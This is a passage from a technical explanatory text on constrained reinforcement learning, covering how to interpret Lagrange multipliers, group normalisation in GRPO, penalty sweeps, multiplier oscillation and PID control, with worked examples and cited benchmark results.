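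Multiplying λ by the limit and dividing by the return gives a ratio without units, which is easier to compare than λ itself. The ratio is the percentage gain in return from a 1% looser limit. In run A it is 4 × 6/42 = 0.57, and it stays at 0.57 if every reward is ten times larger, because λ and the return both grow tenfold. The ratio isn't useful when the return is near zero or negative, or when the reward includes an arbitrary constant.

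Stooke and colleagues divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ to stop a large λ from producing very large changes to the network and destabilising learning. The weight on cost, now λ/(1 + λ), still depends on the reward's units. In run A it would settle at 0.8, or at 0.98 if rewards were ten times larger.

The sizes of the gradients give a better measure. Writing g_R and g_C for the gradients of return and cost, the effective weight of the cost, meaning its share of the policy update, is

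λ‖g_C‖ / (‖g_R‖ + λ‖g_C‖).

If λ is 1, the reward gradient has size 10, and the cost gradient has size 0.1, then the cost supplies about 1% of the update, even though its share of the weight, λ/(1 + λ), is 50%.

This share is one half, in any units, when the policy has reached its best response to λ and could still move either way, because the reward gradient and λ times the cost gradient then cancel. In run A, the reward gradient at a speed of 6 is 4, and the cost gradient of 1 times λ is also 4. A share of 1% with the cost above the limit would mean that the cost has hardly influenced the policy yet, so the run is no evidence that the cost cannot fall. Noise inflates the gradients of individual batches, so it's better to average the gradients over many batches before measuring their size.

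Stooke and colleagues also used this idea to remove the dependence on reward scale. They multiplied the cost gradient by β = ‖g_R‖/‖g_C‖, which makes the reward and cost gradients contribute equally at λ = 1. The learning curves were then nearly identical across the hundredfold range of reward scales. They also tried comparing how much the policy's action probabilities would change after an update on reward alone and after one on cost alone, which worked, but less uniformly.

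With the correction, λ tends towards 1 for any binding constraint, whether the constraint reduces return a little or a lot. The penalty per unit of cost is λβ, so a run that uses the correction has to log β as well.

### Normalisation within a group

Many language models have recently been trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. For each prompt, the model produces a group of responses and a program scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that response.

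Girgis and colleagues examined what this does to a multiplier. The obvious way to add constraints is to combine the signals first, giving response i the score

S_i = λ_R R_i − Σ_k λ_k C_k,i,

where λ_R is the weight on reward and λ_k the multiplier on cost k. GRPO then normalises S. To see the effect, write each signal as its group average plus its standard deviation times a standardised value Z, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The averages cancel, and the advantage becomes

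A_i = (λ_R σ_R/σ_S) Z_R,i − Σ_k (λ_k σ_Ck/σ_S) Z_Ck,i.

The standardised cost therefore has the coefficient λ_k·σ_Ck/σ_S, which Girgis and colleagues call the effective multiplier. It depends on how much each signal varies within the group, and σ_S depends on all the multipliers. They fix this by normalising each signal before combining them, which makes the coefficient exactly λ_k.

A group of four responses shows the difference. The reward weight is 0.2 and the multiplier is 0.8. The standard deviation is 2 for the rewards, 0.5 for the costs, and 0.57 for the combined scores.

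| Response | Reward | Cost | Combined score | Advantage, combined first | Advantage, normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reward, unsafe | 12 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Low reward, unsafe | 8 | 1 | 0.8 | −1.41 | −1.0 |
| High reward, safe | 12 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.41 | 1.0 |
| Low reward, safe | 8 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

When the signals are combined before they are normalised, reward and cost both have a coefficient of 0.71, since 0.2 × 2 and 0.8 × 0.5 are both 0.4. The effective weight of the cost is then 50%, although its multiplier is four times the weight on reward, and the update neither encourages nor discourages the unsafe response with high reward. When each signal is normalised first, the effective weight of the cost is 80% and the update discourages both unsafe responses.

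Neither order is simply correct. Combining the signals first divides every term in the group by the same σ_S, so one violation still counts as much as 0.8/0.2 = 4 units of reward, as the Lagrangian specifies. Normalising first raises that figure to 16 and makes it change with the policy. If only one response in sixteen were unsafe and the rewards varied as before, it would be about 33. Rownak and colleagues prove that, in general, each order preserves one quantity and distorts another. Their truck controller worked better with the signals combined first. Normalising first moved its final charge up to 0.3 percentage points above the permitted band, though they trained that variant only once. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. The order of the two steps matters as much as λ when reading a log, and converting λ into units of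 reward per violation requires the group standard deviations.

Combining first has its largest effect in groups where one signal doesn't vary. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the cost alone determines the advantage, at full strength, for any multiplier above zero. If all the costs are equal, the reward alone determines it, however small λ_R is. Girgis and colleagues keep the weights positive and make them sum to one, so both situations can arise.

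### Small multipliers with large effects, and the reverse

In Girgis and colleagues' gridworld, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid and receives its only reward at the goal. A fifth of the squares are lava, and the agent must keep its battery above 10%. The limits on lava contact and on low battery were both 0.01. Each variant trained for five runs of 512,000 episodes each.

With the signals combined first, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, while the multipliers remained small. Both constraints would look slack in a log of λ and cost, although the effective multipliers were noisy and much larger than the logged ones. At one point, the relative importance of the goal and the lava reversed. In a separate test with fixed weights, a lava weight of only 0.01 brought lava contact close to its minimum. The equal-reward case probably contributes to this,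 since the only reward is at the goal and all eight attempts in a group may miss it. With each signal normalised first, the violation rates rose towards their limits as the multipliers adjusted, and the agent reached the goal more reliably.

The driving experiment failed in the opposite way. Girgis and colleagues trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan a car's path on the NAVSIM benchmark. The main reward covered progress and comfort. The constraints required at least 99% of plans to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and travel in the correct direction.

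When the signals were combined before being normalised, the multiplier for the drivable area rose close to its maximum of 1, and the weight on the main reward fell close to zero. Compliance still stayed below 99% throughout training, while progress along the route kept rising before falling slowly. This pattern looks like an unreachable limit. When each signal was normalised before being combined, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress fell as its weight did.

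The table gives the share of test scenes in which the car stayed on the drivable area. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and stage 2 uses synthetic ones in which the car has to recover from a poor starting position.

| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.756 |
| Signals combined first | 0.887 | 0.784 |
| Each signal normalised first | 0.928 | 0.830 |

The second variant reached a compliance level that the first had missed even with its multiplier near the maximum, so the first variant's failure was weak evidence of what the model could achieve. The second variant made less progress in exchange, scoring 0.796 in stage 1 against 0.868. Neither variant reached 0.99 on these test scenes, which are harder than the ordinary ones. The multiplier curves come from runs that Girgis and colleagues present as representative, so they do not show how often the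 pattern occurs.

A low multiplier can also be misleading when the weights sum to one, because another constraint may have taken the weight. At around 2,500 steps in the second variant, collision avoidance worsened and its multiplier rose sharply, which pushed the drivable-area multiplier down. Girgis and colleagues warn that a single infeasible constraint could completely stall progress on the others. Anyone reading the log therefore needs to look at all the multipliers together, alongside the cost for each constraint.

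### Groups in which every sample has the same cost

Kancheti and colleagues point out that a score shared by every response in a group cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average, so it contributes nothing to the update whatever its weight. They present normalising each score separately as a solution. This helps when costs differ only slightly, but identical costs still standardise to zero. For group-normalised training, the log should therefore include the share of groups in which costs differ between responses.

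For a cost that is either 0 or 1, this share has a simple benchmark. If each sample violates the constraint independently with probability p, a group of G samples contains both outcomes with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With 16 samples per group, as in the driving experiment, the chance that a group contains at least one violation is 81% at a violation rate of 10%, 15% at a rate of 1%, and 1.6% at a rate of 0.1%. As the policy becomes safer, fewer groups carry any information about the cost, even if λ is high.

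The actual share can be far below the benchmark. Suppose the model always violates the constraint in 1% of driving scenes and never in the others. The average violation rate is 1%, but no group contains both outcomes, so the share is zero instead of 15%. Under a limit of 0.5%, λ would rise throughout training while the violation rate stayed at 1%. The limit would look unreachable, but the actual problem would be that the model never produced a safe plan to learn from in those scenes.

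The log should separate groups with identical costs into those with no violations and those in which every sample is a violation. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which studies language models that must follow several instructions at once, notes that the two kinds can have identical normalised advantages. A safe policy would produce many groups without violations. If all-violation groups account for most of the cost, raising λ will not help, but more varied samples might. *MDP-GRPO* varies the randomness of sampling within each group for this reason.

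For costs that can take any value, counting the groups whose costs differ is too crude, because it ignores the size of the differences. If half of a group has a cost of 0.500 and the other half 0.501, separate normalisation gives standardised costs of −1 and 1, the same as for costs of 0 and 1. *MDP-GRPO* warns that such small differences can cause erratic updates. Logging the standard deviation of the cost in each group reveals these cases and provides the numbers needed to calculate the effective weight.

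## Reference runs: no constraint, and a sweep of fixed penalties

Even a complete log covers only the policies that one run passed through. Whether a constraint is binding depends on what the system would have learned without it, and the most direct way to find out is to retrain the system without the constraint.

### Training without the constraint

The unconstrained reference run keeps λ at zero and is otherwise identical to the constrained run, including its recording of the cost. If the cost stays below the limit, the constraint is slack, at least for that training method. The whole cost curve matters, not only its end, because a limit that the reference run exceeded early on could still have changed the course of learning in the constrained run. The reference run belongs in simulation, or wherever violations do no harm, since nothing in it discourages them.

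Stooke and colleagues published this check for four robot tasks with limits between 25 and 200. Ordinary PPO far exceeded every limit and earned higher returns than the constrained versions, so the constraints were not trivially met.

Other benchmarks contain slack constraints. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained PPO and seven cost-aware methods on eight simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25 throughout. The table compares PPO with its Lagrangian version at the easiest of three difficulty levels, with results averaged over ten runs.

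| Task | Cost, no constraint | Return, no constraint | Cost, Lagrangian | Return, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal (reach goals among hazards) | 100.4 | 36.6 | 24.9 | 34.3 |
| Point Push (push a block to a goal) | 227.7 | 64.5 | 17.6 | 26.6 |
| Point Circle (circle inside a boundary) | 45.0 | 127.0 | 25.3 | 89.9 |
| Reacher Reach (move an arm past hazards) | 84.8 | 205.9 | 23.9 | 100.2 |
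| Spider Lift (walk with two feet raised) | 59.5 | 16.8 | 9.6 | 15.5 |
| Humanoid Velocity (run below a speed limit) | 1,153.0 | 5,376 | 12.0 | 2,443 |
| Walker Pathway (step around hazards) | 15.0 | 8,262 | 16.6 | 8,974 |
| Humanoid Height (move under a low ceiling) | 20.2 | 5,230 | 6.4 | 2,793 |

On Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, PPO meets the limit without any constraint, and none of the methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked during training exceeded it. Yet on Humanoid Height the Lagrangian version earned barely half of PPO's return, a loss the limit did not require. Noisy cost measurements may have pushed λ above zero, as they could in run B, or the runs may have differed by chance. A low return in the constrained run is therefore weak evidence that the limit is binding, unless the reference run also breaks the limit.

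When the constraint binds, comparing against the reference run shows roughly how much return is lost by satisfying it. On Point Goal, the Lagrangian version cut the cost by three quarters and lost only 6% of the return. On Reacher Reach it lost 51%, but some of that loss came from the method rather than the constraint. FOCOPS, another constrained method, lost 27% there, with a return of 149.4 and a cost of 24.6.

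The reference run has to use the same algorithm and settings as the main run. Tomilin and colleagues also trained SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, and without a constraint it exceeded the limit on Humanoid Height. A developer who used PPO as the reference for a constrained SAC run would wrongly call that constraint slack. On Point Push, limiting PPO to smaller policy changes at each update raised the Lagrangian version's return from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed near 25. Unconstrained PPO with the original setting had a return of only 64.5, so using it as the reference for the Lagrangian run with smaller updates would make it look as if the constraint had improved performance.

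A reference run can also fail to find the best policy for reward alone. At the second difficulty level of Point Goal, where half of the hazards are solid obstacles, unconstrained PPO had a return of 30.0 at a cost of 97.3, while the constrained method FOCOPS had a return of 73.3 at a cost of 24.6. Removing a constraint cannot lower the highest achievable return, so PPO must have ended with a poor policy. Its high cost doesn't show that the limit is binding, because a better policy for reward alone might also be safe.

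Even a good reference run gives only the average return lost per unit of cost reduction. In run A, the constraint reduced the return by 8 and the cost by 4, an average loss of 2 per unit, but the loss at the limit itself was 4 per unit. Finding the loss per unit at a particular limit requires more points on the cost-return curve.

### A sweep of fixed penalties

To get those points, developers can train at many fixed values of λ and plot each run's return against its cost. The unconstrained run, with λ at zero, is one end of the sweep. Sweeping the limit with an adaptive multiplier should in theory produce the same curve. Paternain and colleagues note that when the duality gap is zero, fixed weights and limits give the same set of trade-offs.

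The March 2026 version of the study by Spoor and colleagues contains an unusually thorough sweep across eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. In four, a small robot moves around a plane and must circle, reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. In the other four, a simulated body runs as fast as it can under a speed constraint.

Spoor and colleagues trained PPO at 25 values of λ from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% larger than the last. They ran each setting with ten random seeds, for 35 million steps per run, and averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training. The sweep took 2,000 runs. They used another 480 to compare the best fixed penalty with the plain and PID updates at two limits per task. The 2,480 runs used about 57,000 CPU core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core machine.

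The curves of return against cost have three shapes. On the circling task, return rises steeply until cost reaches about 20 and then levels off, so a limit below 20 sacrifices a lot of return and a looser limit sacrifices very little. On the button task, the slope is roughly constant. The hopper's curve, described earlier, is steep, then flatter, then steep again.

Spoor and colleagues used the slopes to recommend limits for each task, including at least one where the curve is steep and one where it is flatter.

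| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20, 150 |
| Goal | 15, 40 |
| Button | 50, 150 |
| Push | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker, half-cheetah and ant | 5, 400 |

They advise testing any method at several limits, because the best of their three ways of setting λ changed with the limit, even within the same task. A comparison at a single limit could therefore favour a method that does worse at others.

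### Why the slope matters more than the limit

On the goal task, the runs with the plain update earned 6.62 at a cost of 9.06 and 22.83 at a cost of 25.52. The slope between those points is

(22.83 − 6.62) / (25.52 − 9.06) = 16.21 / 16.46 ≈ 0.98,

or about one unit of return per unit of cost. In this range the constraint has a large effect, since the return more than triples while the cost rises 2.8 times.

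The hopper shows how little the limit itself reveals. The figures below come from the average results that Spoor and colleagues report for it.

| Range of cost | Gain in return | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 25 | 390 | 21 |
| 25 to 358 | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| 358 to 429 | 297 | 4.2 |

Raising the cost limit from 25 to 358 makes it 14 times looser but adds almost nothing to the return. On this curve, limits of 50 and 300 restrict the hopper about equally, although 50 looks far stricter. Tightening the limit from 25 to 6 has a much larger effect on the return.

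These slopes are rough because the lowest and highest points come from fixed penalties, the two in between come from the plain update, and the return at both ends had a standard deviation of about 600 across runs. The flat stretch also can't be entirely real if the hopper can be run with a policy picked at random for each episode. Using the policy with a cost of 429 in 82% of episodes and the one with a cost of 25 in the rest would give an average cost of about 358 and an average return of about 1,927, well above the 1,683 in the data. The true curve therefore probably rises through this range, though still slowly for such a large increase in cost.

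Slopes, like multipliers, depend on units, so they are hard to compare between tasks. With the plain update, the walker's return rose from 3,128 at a cost of 23 to 3,400 at a cost of 382, a slope of 0.76. The slope on the goal task is similar, but for the walker a 17-fold increase in cost adds only 9% to the return. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the speed constraints are more restrictive than the navigation ones because the speed curves are generally steeper, but they attribute the steepness to differences in scale. Percentage changes would be a safer basis for that comparison. Spoor and colleagues also caution that a steep slope doesn't mean a task is hard to learn.

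### Checking the slope against the multiplier

In theory, the slope at each point of a smooth curve equals the penalty that produced that point, just as the slope at a limit equals the optimal multiplier.

Data from a sweep consist of separate points, for which a version of the test with two inequalities is more useful. Suppose that penalty λ₁ gives return R₁ and cost C₁, and that a larger penalty λ₂ gives a lower return R₂ and a lower cost C₂. If each policy has the highest J_R − λJ_C for its own penalty, then

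R₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁C₂ and R₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂C₁.

Rearranging the two gives

λ₁ ≤ (R₁ − R₂) / (C₁ − C₂) ≤ λ₂.

The slope between two points must therefore lie between their penalties. In run A's problem, a penalty of 3 gives a return of 45.5 at a cost of 7, and a penalty of 5 gives 37.5 at a cost of 5, so the slope between them is 4. The inequalities require only that both runs found the best available policy for their penalty. They hold even if the curve isn't smooth or the duality gap isn't zero. They also imply that raising the penalty can never raise the return or the cost. Spoor and colleagues did find small ranges of λ on the push and hopper tasks where return rose with the penalty. They think this may come from smoothing across widely varying runs.

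The goal task appears to fail the test. Spoor and colleagues' fixed penalties for that task are 2.31 at a limit of 25 and 4.67 at a limit of 10, so the slope between those limits should fall between these two penalties. The slope calculated above is 0.98. The most likely explanation is that they used Stooke and colleagues' gradient correction, described earlier, which makes the actual penalty λβ instead of λ. If β was between about 0.2 and 0.4 at both limits, the slope would be consistent with the penalties, but checking this requires a log of β.

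This rescaling can also distort the sweep. In run A's problem, the reward gradient is 10 − x and the cost gradient is 1, so β is 10 − x and the rescaled update is proportional to (10 − x)(1 − λ). At any λ below 1 the vehicle speeds up to 10, and at any λ above 1 it slows down to 2. Only a penalty of exactly 1 can hold it at a speed in between, and then it stays at whatever speed it started. Spoor and colleagues' curves change more gradually, probably because noise in the gradient estimates keeps β away from the exact ratio. It's better to turn the rescaling off for a sweep meant to measure slopes.

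Other scaling can also invalidate the test. Tomilin and colleagues multiply rewards by 0.1 during training but report returns in the original units. If a program scales only the rewards this way, the slope on the plot should be ten times λ. The mismatch described earlier, between the discounted totals that train the policy and the undiscounted ones usually plotted, can invalidate the test as well.

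Random variation limits the test's precision. For the walker's slope of 0.76, the spread of returns across ten runs at each point implies a standard error of about 0.37, without counting variation in cost. Neighbouring penalties in this sweep differ by only 21%, so it is better to compare points several steps apart. If the slope still falls well outside the range after these corrections, at least one of the runs probably hasn't found the best policy for its penalty.

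### Parts of the curve that fixed penalties miss

A sweep can have gaps even when every run trains perfectly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which no fixed penalty leads to the best choice. In the terms used here, a system chooses x between 0 and π/2, with a return of −cos x and a cost of sin x. Under a cost limit of 0.5, the best choice is the x at which sin x = 0.5. But any penalty below 1 leads to the highest possible cost, 1, and any penalty above 1 leads to a cost of zero. This happens because the cost-return curve lies below the straight line between its ends, so for any fixed penalty, at least one end scores higher than every point in between.

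The theorem by Paternain and colleagues rules out such sagging when every policy is available, but a network with a limited range of policies can still produce it. The theorem does allow straight stretches of the curve, which cause a similar problem. In the earlier example, one policy has return 40 and cost 50, another has return 20 and cost 10, and all blends of the two are available. At λ = 0.5 every blend scores 15, so the penalty doesn't favor any of them. A slightly smaller penalty selects the policy with cost 50, and a slightly larger one selects the policy with cost 10.

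When cost jumps between neighbouring penalties, the costs in between may therefore still be achievable. If the limit falls inside such a jump, an adaptive multiplier may keep switching between the two extremes, as in the example by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues.

A coarse sweep can show the same jump for other reasons. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) tried penalties of 1, 5 and 50 on several robot tasks. When a four-legged robot had to run in a circle, the policy trained with a penalty of 1 pursued reward while incurring enormous constraint costs, and the one trained with a penalty of 5 avoided those costs but never learned to earn reward. The useful penalties may lie between 1 and 5, or the higher penalty may have stopped the robot from learning. Testing more values between 1 and 5 would help distinguish these explanations.

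### Cheaper sweeps

Few projects can do 2,000 runs, but three points around the limit are enough to show whether the curve is steep there. Tomilin and colleagues trained the Lagrangian version of PPO at limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return by much more than loosening it to 35 increased it, as expected if the curve flattens as cost rises.

Doing fewer repeated runs is riskier. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) added one million-step run at each of two new limits, 15 and 35, to an existing result at 25 on a simulated racing task. Tightening the limit only increased the violation, so the sweep gave no usable curve. With so few runs, the cause could be chance, too little training or a limit the method cannot meet.

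If only one point matters, a search by halving needs fewer runs than a sweep. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, an image classifier had to set at least half of its connections to zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, two to bracket the answer and five to narrow it down. They argue that one run with an adaptive multiplier can do the same job, which is true for meeting a limit, but that run doesn't measure the slope.

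Runs on smaller models take less compute, but Ramirez and colleagues warn that penalties rarely carry over from one architecture or task to another. A sweep on a small model might suggest where the curve bends, but the penalties themselves would need checking on the full model, which might also be able to satisfy limits that the small one cannot.

Faster simulation, where available, shortens the sweep. Tomilin and colleagues completed a 500-million-step run on Reacher Reach in 13 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. At that speed, a sweep of 25 penalties with ten seeds each would take about 54 hours.

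A single network could also learn the whole sweep. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the policy λ as an extra input and train it across many sampled values. They do so to let λ keep changing after training, but the same network could be tested at each fixed λ to trace the curve. The curve's accuracy would depend on whether the network had learned a good policy for every penalty.

Developers could also branch from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network, taken at the end of the constrained run. They would continue training with λ fixed at, say, 80%, 100% and 125% of its final value, and compare the resulting returns and costs. The branch at 100% shows how much would have changed through extra training alone. Changing the limit partway through a run is a similar test. Stooke and colleagues raised it from 10 to 35 after 5 million steps on a navigation task, and the cost rose, as it should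 if the old limit had been binding.

A branch keeps some of the behavior of the policy it starts from. Tomilin and colleagues tested this by starting constrained training from an unconstrained policy at the hardest difficulty level. On Reacher Reach, every method except FOCOPS then ended above the cost limit. On Walker Pathway, policies trained from scratch were overly cautious, while those that started from the unconstrained policy made better use of the permitted cost. Short branches are therefore good for measuring the slope near the current policy, but they may miss a better policy that is very different from it.

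### Fixed and adaptive multipliers follow different paths

A more basic objection is that the runs in a sweep learn differently from the run they are supposed to explain. A fixed penalty has its full strength from the first step, when the policy hasn't yet learned how to earn reward. An adaptive multiplier can start low and rise later, so the policy may learn the task first and then learn to do it more safely.

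This appears to matter on some tasks. An earlier version of the same study, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), compared the plain multiplier update with the best fixed penalty on the four navigation tasks. They performed about equally on the circle and goal tasks, but the multiplier update did better on the button and push tasks. Spoor and colleagues attribute this advantage to the different learning trajectories.

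The gap is much wider for the simulated ant in the 2026 version. At the tighter of the two limits, the fixed penalty gave an average return of −2,602 at a cost of 0.5, while the plain update gave 3,387 at a cost of 27.8. The difference in cost can't plausibly explain the difference in return, since the fixed-penalty returns had a standard deviation of 6,697. In at least some of those runs, the ant must not have learned to run at all. A slope drawn through that point would make the constraint look extremely restrictive, even though much of the loss came from failed training.

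For this reason, the points from a sweep are best treated as a lower bound on the cost-return curve. Each shows a return that training can achieve at that cost, within sampling error, but a better policy may exist. Adding points from adaptive runs at several limits raises the bound wherever they lie above the sweep. In the earlier version, Spoor and colleagues ran the plain update at six limits from 10 to 200, and on some tasks the adaptive curve lay above the fixed one in places. Choosing the highest point at each cost also favours lucky runs, so it's safer to repeat the best runs with new seeds before calculating a slope.

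## Reading the multiplier's path during training

A sweep of fixed penalties takes many runs, but the path of λ requires only the main run. Much of the path's meaning follows from the update rule.

### The multiplier as a running sum

As long as clipping plays no part, the plain update rule makes λ after K updates equal to

λ_K = λ_0 + η [(J_C,0 − d) + (J_C,1 − d) + … + (J_C,K−1 − d)].

*Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls the multiplier a memory because λ keeps this running total, in which costs below the limit count as negative. Its level reflects the whole run so far, so only its slope shows whether the cost is currently above or below the limit. If λ rises from 1.0 to 1.2 over ten updates with η = 0.01, the cost in those updates averaged 2 above the limit.

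A high λ can therefore outlast the violations that produced it. Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.01, and λ is 3 when the cost drops to 20. λ then falls by 0.05 per update and needs 60 updates to reach zero. During that time, the log shows a positive multiplier and a cost below the limit. Complementary slackness rules out that combination at the optimum, so the run hasn't settled. If the constraint is slack, λ will keep falling to zero and the cost will stay below the limit. If the constraint is binding, the cost will climb back to the limit as the penalty weakens.

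Early in training, λ is usually close to zero when the policy starts to earn reward, and the cost climbs with the reward. λ rises only as violations accumulate. To go from 0 to 4 with η = 0.1, it needs excess costs that total 4/0.1 = 40, as they do in run A (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ...). Halving η would double that total. Early violations are therefore a normal part of a binding run, and a low λ while cost is climbing is a poor guide to how much the constraint will eventually reduce return.

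The policy also lags behind λ. In the monitoring problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent has to divide its time between sites, and the best behaviour changes when a multiplier passes 1. In one run, the multiplier passed 1 around rollout 382,000 and kept growing, but the policy didn't switch until around rollout 390,000 because the agent had to relearn its behaviour.

Noise also accumulates in λ. If each cost measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 and η is 0.01, the errors alone move λ by about 0.01 × 10 × √100 = 1 over 100 updates, before the policy's response corrects any of it. A drift of that size is therefore not evidence of a trend. Some programs try to limit the noise by adding only the positive violations. Liu and colleagues point out that λ then can't fall when the cost does, so its final value reflects old violations indefinitely. Their method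 calculates a target, which is λ plus a multiple of the current excess, clipped at zero, and moves λ part of the way towards it. Once the cost is far enough below the limit, the target is zero and λ decays towards it.

### Why λ and cost oscillate

The two lags together can produce cycles. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021), which uses multipliers to make generated text satisfy several requirements, describes one. The multiplier is still large when the constraint is first met, so it pushes the solution further inside the limit than necessary. The multiplier eventually falls to zero, and the constraint then has no effect on the optimiser until it is violated again and the cycle repeats. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such oscillation to the multiplier's lag behind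 rapid changes in how safely the policy behaves, and argues that the problem gets worse when a network outputs a separate multiplier for each situation.

Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, traces the method behind these updates to work by Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa in 1958. Platt and Barr (1987), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, applied it to neural networks, and its dynamics are those of a weight on a spring. To see why, take a policy with a single parameter and let x be its distance from the best constrained value. Let m be the distance of λ from its ideal value. Near the optimum, a is the curvature of the Lagrangian (how sharply it falls away on either side of the best policy), c is the increase in cost per unit of x, and α is the policy's step size. Each update then changes the two quantities by

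change in x = −α(a x + c m)
change in m = η c x.

Treating the updates as continuous and eliminating m gives

x″ + αa x′ + αηc² x = 0.

The middle term is friction, which comes from the curvature, and the last term is the spring, which comes from λ. Baelde derives the condition for oscillation in this simplified model:

η/α > a²/(4c²).

A cycle lasts about 2π/(c√(αη)) updates if the friction is weak, and the swings shrink by a factor of about e^(−αa/2) per update.

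The slowed version of run A, in which the vehicle moved only 2% of the way to its best speed at each update, fits these formulas. In that run, a and c are both 1, α is 0.02 and η is 0.1, so the ratio is 5, above the threshold of 0.25, and the predicted cycle is 140 updates. The cost reached its low point around update 83 and its next peak around update 155. That half cycle of 72 updates implies a full cycle of about 144. The oscillation would disappear if η were below about 0.005.

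The quarter-cycle lag between cost and λ, seen earlier in the slowed run A, arises because λ keeps rising until the cost falls below the limit. Stooke and colleagues recognised this lag as typical of badly tuned integral control, which responds to accumulated error. But the lag doesn't prove that λ causes the swings. Because λ is a running sum of the cost's deviation from the limit, it trails any regular cycle in the cost by a quarter of the cycle's length, whatever the cause. Two short experiments can test whether λ is responsible. One continues from a checkpoint with λ frozen at its recent average, which stops the swings if λ was causing them. The other doubles η, which should shorten the cycle by about 30% if λ is causing it and leave it unchanged otherwise.

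Oscillation is likely with common settings. Baelde found that the default step size for λ is 117 to 167 times the policy's in three standard code libraries. The usual convergence proofs, however, assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. At those ratios, the model predicts oscillation unless a is more than about 20 times c. The comparison is rough because optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps.

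Some swings in λ are appropriate. An agent that bids for advertising space under a daily budget faces different traffic at night and in the evening, so the right multiplier changes through the day. Baelde shows that λ can follow such changes accurately if they are slow enough, and that the size of its swings then depends on the environment, not on the step sizes.

A regular change in the environment can also set off a larger oscillation in the multiplier. In Baelde's test, the cost of an action rose and fell by 40% in a steady cycle. The policy learned from a cost critic trained on thousands of stored samples, so the critic's estimates averaged over the cycle, while λ followed the last ten measurements. When λ's step size was about 100 times the policy's, the multiplier locked into an oscillation with a period of two environmental cycles in all ten runs at the critical frequency, but it did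 so in no runs when the ratio was 10. Giving the critic the current phase of the cycle prevented the locking in all 75 runs that included this change.

The locked runs kept their average cost within the limit, but the return fell from 0.248 to 0.227. λ was zero 25% of the time, although the constraint was binding and the ideal multiplier was 0.7. λ can therefore return to zero repeatedly even when the constraint is binding. The cost while λ is zero is more informative, because it stays below the limit in a slack run but climbs above it in an oscillating binding run.

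### PID control

Stooke and colleagues introduced PID control of the multiplier in 2020. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. At each update, their algorithm calculates

I ← max(0, I + J_C − d)
λ ← max(0, K_P (J_C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − J_prev)),

where J_prev is the previous cost and the three K values are constants called gains. The integral part, K_I·I, is the old running sum. The proportional part responds to the current excess, and the derivative part responds to a rising cost even before it reaches the limit. With K_P and K_D at zero, the algorithm reduces to the plain update.

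In the spring model, the proportional part increases the friction from αa to α(a + K_P c²). For the slowed run A, K_P = 1 would double the friction, and a K_P of about 3.5 would remove the oscillation near the optimum.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints. In the button-pressing task DoggoButton1, the plain update with K_I = 0.01 made cost and return oscillate at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding K_P = 1 damped the oscillation at every limit. In another test at a limit of 200, derivative control removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

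They varied the step size, K_I, in DoggoGoal2, where the robot walks to a series of goals among hazards under a limit of 50. As K_I increased, the plain update's oscillations became shorter and smaller until they vanished, but the return fell. With proportional control (K_P of 0.25 or 1), most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, and the return stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. Proportional control therefore made a wide range of step sizes workable. It also achieved combinations of high return and low total violation that the plain update never reached.

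Swings in the multiplier explain the lost return at high K_I. On DoggoButton1 with K_I = 0.1, the cost curve showed no oscillation, but a plot of individual updates showed the cost's share of the weight, λ/(1 + λ), jumping between its extremes during the first 500 updates. Training was alternating between optimizing only the reward and only the cost. The log should keep λ unsmoothed, because smoothing can hide these jumps and the cost curve may not show them.

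Baelde notes that the shrinking oscillations on DoggoGoal2 seem to contradict the spring model, in which a faster λ makes the friction relatively weaker. Baelde conjectures that the policy's improvement disturbs the cost at its own pace, and that a fast enough multiplier no longer matches that pace. If so, the swings should be largest at some intermediate K_I, but nobody has tested this.

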